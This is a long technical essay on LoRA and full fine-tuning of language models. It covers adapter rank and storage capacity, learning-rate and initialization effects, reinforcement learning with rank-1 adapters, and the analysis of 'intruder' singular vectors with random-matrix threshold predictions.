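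That step fails for a simple kind of learning. Suppose a model already has a mechanism for looking up facts about a function in a programming library. A vector kᵢ, the key, represents the function's name, and a weight matrix turns it into a vector vᵢ that describes what the function does. Fine-tuning can teach the model n new functions with the update

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

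If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, then ΔWkᵢ = vᵢ, so the matrix returns the right description for every new name. If the descriptions are also linearly independent, the update has rank n. Learning a thousand functions therefore takes a thousand directions, but the model still looks them up the same way as before. The extraction and addition components discussed earlier were the opposite case, in which a rank-one change created a joint computation that the base model lacked.

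An update can need more rank simply because there is more to store. It may also only appear to need more rank, if LoRA is harder to train well than the full matrix. A third possibility is that the new domain is so far from the pretraining text that the model must make many small adjustments, for example to vocabulary and layout. Biderman and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why rank 64 was enough for mathematics instructions but not for code, which is that mathematics problems written in English are closer to Llama-2's pretraining text.

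Distance from the pretraining text does not explain the results for continued pretraining. Language classifiers label 99.7% of OpenWebMath as English, and training on it caused the least forgetting of the four datasets. Yet the gap between LoRA at rank 256 and full fine-tuning was more than twice as wide on OpenWebMath as on code. LoRA can also fall short outside difficult domains. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on over 100 ordinary language tasks, in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning.

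### How much an adapter can hold

In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab make the fullest case for the storage explanation. They studied how dataset size relates to adapter size, using newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They varied the rank from 1 to 512, tried a range of learning rates at every setting, and measured the loss on predicted text, which is less noisy than a benchmark score.

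They trained for one pass over Tulu 3, a set of general instructions, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning examples. With full fine-tuning and with high-rank LoRA, the loss fell along nearly the same line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of training steps. Lower-rank adapters followed this line at first and then fell behind it, sooner at lower ranks. After that, they kept learning, but more slowly than full fine-tuning.

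Thinking Machines Lab interprets the point of departure as the moment when the adapter runs out of capacity. Two rough figures from its discussion make it possible to check this against the 2024 results. Earlier experiments with synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per trained number, and typical text carries about 1 bit per token that the model cannot already predict. A LoRA adapter on all the main matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million numbers per unit of rank, which gives:

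| | Millions of bits |
|---|---|
| Capacity at rank 16 | 80 |
| Capacity at rank 64 | 320 |
| Capacity at rank 256 | 1,280 |
| Code instructions | 73 |
| Mathematics instructions | 103 |
| 20 billion tokens of raw text | 20,000 |

The raw text is about sixteen times too large for even the rank-256 adapter, while both instruction sets fit into it easily. These sizes match the main pattern in the scores. They also match the result for the mathematics instructions, which are slightly too large for rank 16 but fit comfortably into rank 64, where LoRA nearly caught up.

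Other details fit less well with the idea that the adapter ran out of room. The rank-64 adapter should have four times the capacity needed for the code instructions, but after four passes over them it was still 5 points behind full fine-tuning. A lack of room should also make the gap widen as training continues. In mathematics it did, from 3.1 points at 4 billion tokens to 9.1 at 20 billion. In code, the gap between rank 256 and full fine-tuning peaked at 5.9 points at 4 billion tokens, then narrowed to 3.9. The capacity estimate is also crude. It assumes one bit per token, which is enough to memorise the text, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model needs less than that to learn what carries over to new text.

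More direct tests support the general idea. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), higher-rank adapters memorised more new facts, and each fixed rank had a limit on how many it could store. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports that the rank had to roughly double each time the number of documents to memorise doubled, though this result comes from one random seed and at most 99 documents. Both results are about storing facts, which can require a high-rank update without any new mechanism.

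Storage is probably not the only limit, however. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss after one pass over 5,000 examples kept improving up to rank 64, even though a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model can store over 17,000 bits per example and so should not have been full. Rank 16 was only 0.003 to 0.006 nats worse than rank 64 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the researchers did not retune the learning rate for each rank, which could explain so small a difference.

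### Learning rate, batch size and choice of layers

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models put the ratio at 9.8. Biderman and colleagues had found the same tenfold ratio in instruction tuning. mlsquare found it again for Qwen3-4B in *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, where LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on a small dataset.

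For continued pretraining on code, however, Biderman and colleagues list the same learning rate, 0.00001, for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at every rank. For mathematics, they gave LoRA a rate four times higher than full fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines Lab's analysis, the size of LoRA's first updates is proportional to the learning rate times α. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, so the rank-256 adapter began with updates 16 times as large as the rank-16 adapter's. The adapters therefore differed in how fast they started to learn as well as in capacity, which makes the ordering of code scores by rank weaker evidence about capacity than it seems.

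The scores early in the run support the same conclusion. After 1 billion tokens of code, the three adapters scored between 14.1% and 14.3%, while full fine-tuning scored 17.2%. One adapter had sixteen times the capacity of another but did no better, so lack of capacity probably wasn't why all three scored below full fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether a better learning rate would have closed the final gap. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) confirmed the tenfold ratio for small α but found that it shrinks as α grows. At learning rates that suit full fine-tuning, the best α was at least 256 in all four of the paper's settings. The rank-16 and rank-64 adapters had lower α values, 32 and 128. The rank-256 adapter had an α of 512, so its learning rate may have been reasonable, but it still finished behind.

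On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update) grew, and that raising the rank did not help. They attribute this to training a product of two matrices instead of the matrix itself. If so, some of LoRA's deficit is unrelated to rank. But batch size can't be the main cause of the 2024 gap, because Biderman and colleagues used batches of up to about 786,000 tokens throughout, including in instruction tuning, where rank 256 nearly caught up. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) also reports that LoRA tolerates larger batches when the dataset is larger, which should have helped in the longest runs.

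The choice of layers explains some older reports of poor LoRA performance. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP layers alone, even with the same number of trained values (rank 256 on attention against rank 128 on MLP). Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not help further. Biderman and colleagues likewise found that most of the gain on code came from the MLP layers, and called them the primary site of learning in their experiments. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that this happens because most of the weights are in the MLP layers, and the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how the model changes early in fine-tuning. The advantage of MLP layers may therefore not be evidence that new mechanisms form there.

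Tuning the learning rate can by itself change scores on code and mathematics. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then tuned it for plain LoRA and nine variants, and the best scores of all ten methods were within 1–2% of one another on tasks that included about 100,000 examples each of mathematics and code. One of the variants, RandLoRA, can produce full-rank updates with few trained parameters, so it should have scored higher than the others if these tasks required high-rank updates.

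Changing LoRA's initialization can also close much of its gap to full fine-tuning without adding rank. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) sets the adapter's initial directions from the gradients that full fine-tuning would follow. With a reference rank of 8 on Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the gap on HumanEval from 8.5 points to 1.8 and slightly beat full fine-tuning on GSM8K. Some of that improvement may be due to an untuned baseline. In the sweeps of *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), an earlier method of this kind beat plain LoRA by 11 points on GSM8K at a very low learning rate, but plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants. Either way, differences of several points on code or mathematics can come from how LoRA is trained at a fixed rank. However, none of these studies repeats the 20-billion-token runs, and Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA does worse when the data resemble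 pretraining.

### Mathematics at rank 1

Thinking Machines Lab's experiments with RLVR suggest that mathematics does not in itself require high-rank updates. The lab trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, avoiding Qwen models because their pretraining gives them a head start in mathematics. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the method. On DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, Qwen3-8B improved almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning. Under both methods, its solutions grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking.

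They had expected this because a correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most one bit per attempt, the limit that Morris and colleagues also use. Their derivation starts from the policy-gradient methods used for RLVR, in which each attempted solution changes the weights by

$$G = S \cdot A$$

Here S is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt scored than the others on the same problem. S depends only on the model and the text it produced. Everything the update reveals about the unknown reward function R therefore has to come through the single number A:

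$$I(G; R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

Here, I is mutual information and H is entropy, both given the training history, and B is the number of distinct values that A can take. If A can take two values, the limit is one bit. The MATH run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt it provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters.

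The inequality limits what training can learn about which answers are right. It does not limit the rank of the update from full fine-tuning, because S can point in a different direction for every attempt. A model that never succeeds learns nothing, since A is always zero. The argument therefore explains only why a small adapter is enough.

This result has mostly held up in replications. In Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide that shares the original's title, a rank-1 adapter matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps of mathematics training on SmolLM3-3B. The curves show reward on the training problems rather than accuracy on new ones.

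*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems. A rank-1 update scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3%, a difference well within the spread between random seeds. Accuracy was 73.1% at rank 64, then collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse with the same base model, so the cause is probably the training recipe, which Kazakov and Javat kept the same at every rank. The failed rank-256 update even had a higher effective rank than the working rank-64 update (18.0 against 13.8, computed from squared singular values).

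Some evidence points the other way. Kazakov and Javat also trained on logic puzzles, where rank 8 scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning 19.1%, on one seed. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from a larger model. Its average score was 40.5% before training. It stayed at 40.5% with rank 1 and rose to 43.9% with rank 16, 42.5% with rank 32 and 44.9% with full fine-tuning. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum of trainable capacity. But they used one learning rate for every method, and when they varied it for LoRA they tried only lower values. The best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning differ tenfold, so a comparison at a shared rate can't show whether a low score came from too little rank or too little training. Rank 16 also scored higher than rank 32, which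 suggests that differences of a point or so are noise.

### The same tests at a lower rank

The 2024 scores give good reason to doubt that improving on GSM8K and HumanEval required high-rank updates. Full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages reached 29.3% on GSM8K, while a rank-16 adapter on the same base model reached 58.0% after four passes through the mathematics instructions. On HumanEval, a rank-16 adapter trained on code instructions scored 35.8%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning on raw code. Rank 16 was therefore enough for a much larger improvement on both tests than the one that had seemed to require thousands of directions.

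Part of this improvement may be practice with the format, because the instruction data were closer to the tests and MetaMathQA consists largely of rewritten training problems from GSM8K and MATH. This supports the point about rank, since what an adapter has to store depends on everything in its training data. Predicting 20 billion tokens of web pages involves a vast number of names, formulas and phrases that no GSM8K problem tests. An adapter can use its capacity for those and have little left for arithmetic.

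In continued pretraining on the same raw text, full fine-tuning learned things that a rank-256 adapter did not. These may include new mechanisms, but the higher scores could also come from stored facts or from old mechanisms that full fine-tuning adjusted more thoroughly.

Equal scores are also weak evidence that two models work in the same way. Rank-256 LoRA and full fine-tuning tied on HumanEval after instruction tuning, but the fully tuned model had forgotten more and produced fewer distinct solutions per problem. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) comes closer to comparing what LoRA and full fine-tuning teach. It measures how much more a model gains from practising problems that share a solution method with the test than from problems that share its topic. Across four models, this advantage averaged 12.0 points with rank-16 LoRA and 11.1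 with full fine-tuning. The two therefore generalised similarly on average, though for Llama-3-8B the advantage was 11.4 points with LoRA and 6.9 with full fine-tuning.

A direct test would be to find the components that produce correct GSM8K answers in the fully tuned model, then check whether the base model and the rank-256 model contain the same joint computation. Biderman and colleagues have released their checkpoints and adapters, so other researchers could run this test.

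## Whether new singular vectors mark new structure

Rank doesn't show where an update's directions point, so researchers who want to know whether training added something new can instead check whether the tuned matrix has directions that the pretrained matrix lacked. Shuttleworth and colleagues made this comparison and found new leading directions, the intruder dimensions defined earlier, in LoRA models but hardly any after full fine-tuning. If intruder dimensions marked new mechanisms, this would mean that LoRA builds new mechanisms while full fine-tuning reuses existing ones. The scores and ranks on code and mathematics suggested instead that full fine-tuning builds more new mechanisms than LoRA does.

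### How to find an intruder dimension

The procedure takes one weight matrix at a time. It computes the SVD of the pretrained matrix and of the tuned matrix, then takes the k output vectors of the tuned matrix with the largest singular values. Shuttleworth and colleagues usually set k to 10. For each of these vectors y, it computes the cosine similarity with every output vector uᵢ of the pretrained matrix and keeps the largest. The vector is an intruder if even this best match falls below a threshold ε:

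$$\max_i |\cos(y, u_i)| < \varepsilon$$

The absolute value is there because an SVD leaves the sign of each vector arbitrary. The model's count is the total number of intruders across all the matrices.

A vector can fail this test even though the output vectors of the pretrained matrix form a complete basis. Every output direction is a combination of those basis vectors, but a combination of many need not be close to any one of them. A vector's squared cosines with the n basis vectors sum to 1, so their average is 1/n and the largest cosine is at least 1/√n. The largest cosine equals this minimum when the cosines with all the basis vectors are equal in size. In two dimensions the minimum is 0.71, which is far from orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the largest cosine for a random direction is typically only about 0.06.

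An intruder is therefore a mixture of pretrained singular vectors in which none dominates. At ε = 0.5, each pretrained vector must account for less than a quarter of the intruder's squared length, so an even mixture of just five qualifies, with a cosine of 0.45 to each. At ε = 0.8, an even mixture of two is enough.

Such small mixtures can arise when two singular values are nearly equal, because a slight change to the matrix can then rotate their vectors into each other. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *The Intruder Threshold* that the gaps between leading singular values in real models are too small for standard perturbation bounds to rule this out. An intruder that appears only at a high threshold is weak evidence of anything new, which is why Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated their counts over a wide range of ε and k.

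The procedure also examines only output vectors. If training makes a matrix respond to a new combination of inputs but write the result along an old output direction, the count doesn't change.

### Which models have intruders

In the most controlled comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64 and with full fine-tuning, aiming for similar accuracy. On MultiNLI, rank 1 scored 86.8% and full fine-tuning 87.5%. Adapters of rank 16 or less consistently produced intruders among the top ten singular vectors. Rank 64 produced few or none, and full fine-tuning almost none, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

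For larger models they used existing checkpoints, including Biderman and colleagues' Llama-2-7B models. Intruders appeared in the Llama models at ranks as high as 256. The rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and its curve of intruders against threshold closely resembled that of full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar later found intruders in at most 0.5% of the matrices of two newer models after full fine-tuning.

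The exception is the fully fine-tuned code model, which had some intruders in its top ten vectors at the higher thresholds, though many fewer than the LoRA models. In an appendix, Shuttleworth and colleagues extended the search to the whole spectrum, with ε at 0.5. LoRA still had more intruders than full fine-tuning on most datasets, but the two looked very similar on code. They attribute the similarity to code's distance from the pretraining text.

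This partly restores the earlier account, because full fine-tuning on code did produce many output vectors with no close match in the pretrained matrix, though they weren't leading ones. But the weaker singular values of a large matrix are close together, so small random changes to the weights can mix their vectors. A count over the whole spectrum can therefore reflect noise as well as structure, and the counts for code have no noise baseline.

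The contrast between the two methods may not extend to image models. In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning methods and found that full fine-tuning produced some of the highest intruder counts in the image classifier ViT-Base but some of the lowest in RoBERTa-base.

Training settings also change the number of intruders while the model learns the same task about equally well. In a sweep on MultiNLI with rank-8 adapters, larger learning rates produced more intruders but similar accuracy after five epochs. Training on more data also added intruders at rank 8, but rank-1 adapters had similar numbers regardless of dataset size. Freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the count. Changing the random seed had almost no effect on it.

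The scale α had a particularly large effect. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed it at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, adapters of every rank had intruders. One of these adapters had rank 768, high enough to allow a full-rank update to a 768 by 768 matrix, but the effective rank of its updates stayed below 100. Updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400.

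### Weakening the leading intruder

Counting intruders can't show what they do, so Shuttleworth and colleagues intervened on them. In every matrix that had an intruder, they took the one with the largest singular value and multiplied its strength by a factor λ:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ belong to the tuned matrix. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the intruder is gone. They then measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task and forgetting, meaning how far the loss on text like the pretraining data had risen above that of the base model. The table gives the percentage change in each, relative to the unmodified tuned model:

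| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMathQA | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMathQA | 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMathQA | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, code instructions | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, code instructions | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
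| Llama-2-7B, code instructions | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, MultiNLI | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, MultiNLI | 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −1.9 | −23.1 |

The most striking case is the rank-256 mathematics adapter, where cutting the leading intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%, or about one problem in the GSM8K test. The adapter therefore did not need those directions at full strength to keep nearly all of its accuracy.

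Lower-rank adapters depended more on their intruders. At rank 16, the same cut lowered accuracy on mathematics by a relative 15.0%, which is more than 100 GSM8K problems if the adapter started near the 58% that Biderman and colleagues reported. For the rank-1 adapter on MultiNLI, λ = 0.1 lowered accuracy by a relative 18.7%. This would be expected if the top intruder makes up a larger share of a smaller update. A rank-1 adapter gives each matrix only one new direction, while a rank-256 adapter has many others that can support the task when one is weakened. Even so, the rank-1 model scored about 70% after the cut, compared with about 33% for guessing.

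In the code results, accuracy fell less at rank 16 than at rank 256, which doesn't match the pattern. But these results are too noisy to count against it, since a 4.3% fall from a HumanEval score near 50% is only three or four problems.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues also weakened a neighbouring pretrained singular vector of similar strength in each RoBERTa matrix. This increased forgetting, and it hurt task accuracy more than weakening the intruder did. Strengthening intruders by half left accuracy roughly flat and increased forgetting a lot. The benefit of weakening is therefore specific to intruders, and the experiment is good evidence that they cause some of the forgetting.

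The experiment is weaker evidence that intruder dimensions cause most of the forgetting. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Shuttleworth and colleagues call forgetting "vastly localized to the intruder dimension". But the largest reduction in forgetting in their tables is 52%, for a rank-8 adapter that judges whether two questions are duplicates, and most are far smaller. Some of the remaining forgetting may come from second and third intruders, which the experiment did not change, and the rest must come from changes that are not intruders.

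### Forgetting across checkpoints and tasks

Consistent with the intervention, checkpoints with more intruders tended to forget more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 in the learning-rate sweep on RoBERTa and 0.59 for the Llama-2-7B models, both statistically significant. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with task accuracy in either RoBERTa (−0.34, p = 0.22) or Llama-2-7B (−0.32, p = 0.087).

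The correlation of 0.971 between intruders and forgetting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checkpoints come from a few runs at different learning rates and stages of training, and training longer or at a higher learning rate would increase both. It is also uncertain whether intruders are unrelated to accuracy. The p-value of 0.22 for that correlation implies only about 15 checkpoints, and even if they were independent, the data would fit a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.7 and 0.2. The rescaling experiment is much better evidence on both points.

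Models can also forget without gaining intruders. After training on a single task, models trained with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even when both fitted the task equally well, and forgot more only at high learning rates. Full fine-tuning must therefore damage the model's older abilities in some way that leaves its leading singular vectors in place.

The order reversed when training continued over several tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, merging the LoRA adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. To test an earlier task, they retrained only its classification head, the small final layer that turns the model's output into a label, so the scores reflect whether the rest of the network still computed what the task required. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA at every rank than with full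 fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task added its own intruders to the LoRA models, while the fully tuned model kept most of its original leading vectors.

Accumulating intruders would explain this. Cadenhead and colleagues also found more intruders after training and merging a chain of adapters on one task than after training a single adapter. But Shuttleworth and colleagues did not report weakening the accumulated intruders to see whether performance on the old tasks recovered. Low-rank adapters differ from full fine-tuning in other ways, including their learning rates, so the explanation is plausible but less well established than the single-task result.

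### An objection to comparing vectors one by one

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, argue that cosine similarity between singular vectors is the wrong way to detect new directions. Their reason is that the units inside a network have no natural order. If two hidden units swap places, and the next matrix swaps its inputs to match, the network computes exactly the same function. The singular vectors of its matrices can still change. Their example is a two-layer network with the first matrix

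$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the matrix's rows leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the best match between any old and new output singular vector is only 0.74. In a large network, thoroughly reshuffling the rows could make nearly every such vector look like an intruder.

This is mathematically correct but unlikely to explain the intruders in LoRA models. Fine-tuning starts with every unit in its original place, and a low-rank update can't move many of them. Swapping two rows of a matrix is a rank-one change, so in a full-rank 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-256 adapter could make at most 256 separate swaps. That would move 512 units and leave 3,584 in place. A leading singular vector spread evenly over the units would still have a cosine of about 0.875 with the original vector, well above a threshold of 0.5.

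The rescaling experiment also suggests that an intruder is not just an old direction with its units relabelled. If it were, weakening it should worsen the model's predictions on pretraining text, as weakening the neighbouring pretrained vectors did, but weakening intruders improved those predictions.

Wang and colleagues propose a definition based on subspaces. They keep the r₀ leading output vectors of the pretrained matrix that together hold a set share of its squared singular values, and call the space that these vectors span S₀. A unit vector u in the output space of the tuned matrix is then an intruder if little of it lies in S₀:

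$$\lVert P_{S_0} u \rVert^2 < \varepsilon$$

where P projects onto S₀. In the three models they examined, roughly the top two thirds of the directions held more than 99% of the squared singular values.

Reordering units can affect this definition, as their own example shows, although they state that it does not. The leading direction of W₁ accounts for 99.6% of the sum of its squared singular values, so with a cut-off of 99%, S₀ consists of that direction alone. After the swap, the new leading vector has a cosine of 0.74 with that direction, so its squared projection onto S₀ is 0.55. Reordering the output units moves both the vectors and the subspace, and reordering only the inputs moves neither, so the new definition has no advantage on this point.

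It does handle mixtures differently. Consider three possible leading vectors of a tuned 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with S₀ covering two thirds of the directions:

| Leading vector of the tuned matrix | Best cosine with one pretrained vector | Share of squared length in S₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of five leading pretrained vectors | 0.45 | 1 |
| One pretrained vector from the weakest third | 1 | 0 |
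| Random direction | about 0.06 | about 0.67 |

With either threshold at 0.5, the two definitions disagree on every row. The first row favours the subspace definition, because a rotation among directions the matrix already used heavily is unlikely to be new structure. The second row is less clear. The pretrained matrix contained that direction but barely used it, and Hu and colleagues describe amplifying such directions as what fine-tuning normally does. The third row favours the cosine test. A random direction is as unrelated to the old vectors as a direction can be, but two thirds of it falls inside S₀ because S₀ is so large.

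The disagreement also affects VeFA, the method Wang and colleagues introduce. It multiplies each input channel of a frozen matrix by a trained scale, so W₀ becomes W₀(I + Λ), with Λ diagonal. They say VeFA creates no intruders because its outputs stay within the column space of W₀. But if W₀ is full-rank, that space contains every possible output, so the restriction excludes outputs only once they discard the weak directions. VeFA could still create intruders by the cosine test, because greatly enlarging one channel can make a mixture of many old output vectors a top singular vector.

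Their experiments nonetheless support the link between new directions and lost abilities. When they projected LoRA updates onto S₀, removing the parts outside it, the models often recovered some of the accuracy they had lost on other tasks. Projection also makes an update smaller, which could explain part of the recovery. In RoBERTa-large, most of each LoRA update already lay inside S₀, and layers with many intruders did not always have a large component outside it. The number of intruders is therefore a poor measure of how much of the update they account for.

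### From a new direction to a new mechanism

An intruder is new relative to one matrix. The layers of a language model add their outputs to a shared running vector, which later layers read. Another matrix may already write to a direction that is missing from the first matrix's leading singular vectors, and later layers may already use it. In that case, the intruder could provide a new input to an existing mechanism. Researchers would have to trace which components respond to the intruder to find out, because its cosine similarities and singular value don't show this.

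In the rescaling experiment, the leading intruders in the rank-256 mathematics adapter had more than three times the strength that the skill needed, so a large singular value doesn't show that a direction is important for the task. The direction may still matter, because the intruder is still present at λ = 0.3 and a weak signal may be enough to affect later layers. The low-rank adapters lost accuracy when their intruders shrank, so at least some of those directions contribute to the behaviour. They could do so whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or reused an old one, since an update that redirects an old mechanism also has to act through some direction.

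The absence of intruders doesn't reliably show that a model reused existing mechanisms either. RoBERTa reached nearly the same accuracy on the same tasks with leading intruders after low-rank LoRA and without them after full fine-tuning. If the tasks required a new mechanism, full fine-tuning built it without producing a leading intruder; otherwise, LoRA produced intruders while reusing existing mechanisms. Intruders could still mark new mechanisms only if LoRA built them for tasks that full fine-tuning solved with old ones. That is possible, but Shuttleworth and colleagues compared weights, accuracy and forgetting, none of which identifies the components that produce the answers.

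## Why the training method may explain the spectrum instead

Low-rank LoRA produced intruders, while full fine-tuning produced hardly any, even when both reached similar accuracy on the same tasks. A simple explanation is that intruders depend on how strong an update is and how few directions it uses, regardless of what the model learned. Random-matrix theory supports this explanation, because it predicts that a strong enough update will create a new leading singular vector even if the update has no learned content.

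### Adding a random direction to a random matrix

*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) derives how adding a low-rank matrix changes the leading singular values and vectors of a large random matrix. For an n by n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n, the largest singular value approaches 2 as n grows. We can then add a rank-one matrix s·uvᵀ, where u and v are random unit vectors and s is its strength.

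If s is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2, and the leading output vector shows no trace of u. The matrix already has many directions with strengths close to 2, and a weak addition gets lost among them. If s exceeds 1, a separate singular value appears above the rest, and its output vector û partly points along u:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = s + \frac{1}{s}, \qquad (\hat{u}\cdot u)^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{s^2}$$

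| Strength s | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

At s = 2, the new vector has a squared overlap of 0.75 with the added direction. That direction is random, so in a large matrix the new vector isn't close to any old singular vector and counts as an intruder. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the update that created it has only 0.1% as much energy as the matrix.

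Spreading the same energy evenly over 16 random directions gives each a strength of 2/√16 = 0.5. This doesn't exceed 1, so no new leading vector appears. Four directions would also be enough to prevent one, since each would have a strength of exactly 1. Only the concentrated update creates an intruder, even though the two updates are equally large and equally meaningless.

### A threshold for each weight matrix

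Pretrained weight matrices aren't Gaussian, so their thresholds have to come from their own spectra. Xie and Alanwar take the general version of the theorem and apply it to the measured singular values of each matrix. They imagine multiplying the trained LoRA update by a number m, where m = 1 is the adapter as trained. An intruder should appear once m exceeds

$$m^* = \frac{s_{\text{crit}}}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}, \qquad s_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D(z)}}$$

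The denominator of m* is the strength of the update's strongest direction: σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, and α/r is LoRA's scaling factor. The numerator is the critical strength, which depends only on the pretrained matrix:

$$D(z) = \varphi(z)\left[c\,\varphi(z) + \frac{1-c}{z}\right], \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}$$

Here the σᵢ are the p pretrained singular values, c is the matrix's smaller dimension divided by its larger one, and z is a point just above the largest pretrained singular value.

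When many singular values are close to the largest, the sum φ is large and the critical strength is low. For the square Gaussian matrix, c and φ both equal 1 at z = 2, so the critical strength is 1, as in the example. For a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, the critical strength is zero, so any addition creates a new largest singular value. If most singular values are far below the largest, the critical strength is close to the largest singular value.

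The formula assumes that the update's strongest input and output vectors point in random directions relative to the pretrained singular vectors. Training makes this only partly true. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would follow and η is the learning rate, then Shuttleworth and colleagues' derivation gives LoRA's update after one step of plain gradient descent as

$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^{\top} A$$

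At this point A still holds its random starting values, so the update can respond only to randomly chosen input directions. But its output directions come from G, which depends on the data and the pretrained weights. The formula is therefore most useful as a null hypothesis. If the directions an adapter learns don't affect when intruders appear, real adapters should cross the threshold where the formula predicts.

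Xie and Alanwar say the formula has no fitted parameters, but they had to choose z because φ becomes infinite at the largest singular value. Moving z from 0.01% to 3% above that value changed the critical strength by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their seven main base models, and by 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two. This is a large range for a formula whose main test requires accuracy within a factor of two, although they fixed the test's rules before running it.

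### Predicted and measured thresholds

For the main test, Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters of rank 16 or 256, mostly on mathematics problems. The base models included transformers and Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention layers. For each adapted matrix, they tried 25 values of m covering a hundredfold range and recorded the lowest that produced an intruder. In 82% of the 9,840 scans, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one. The formula did about as well (81%) on six adapters that other people had trained with unknown settings.

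This figure is less impressive next to simple baselines. Using each adapter's median measured threshold as the prediction for all its matrices put 83% of matrices within a factor of two, though this method requires running the scans first. Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested a cruder rule, that a random direction becomes an intruder when its strength exceeds the largest pretrained singular value. That rule put 71% within a factor of two and ranked the matrices within each adapter slightly better than the full formula did (average rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.66).

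The formula is better at predicting which matrices will have intruders in the adapter as trained. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it placed the first closer to its threshold, or further past it, 89% of the time on average (an AUC of 0.89), while a constant threshold does no better than chance.

Ignoring a few isolated large singular values when placing z also helps, raising the rank correlation to 0.90. The geometric mean of this version of the formula and the original put 98% of thresholds within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar chose this average after seeing the results for their own adapters, but it reached 99.7% on the six outside adapters.

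All the versions compare the update's strength with the pretrained spectrum and use no information about the task. Their success is evidence that the update's strength and concentration largely determine where intruders appear.

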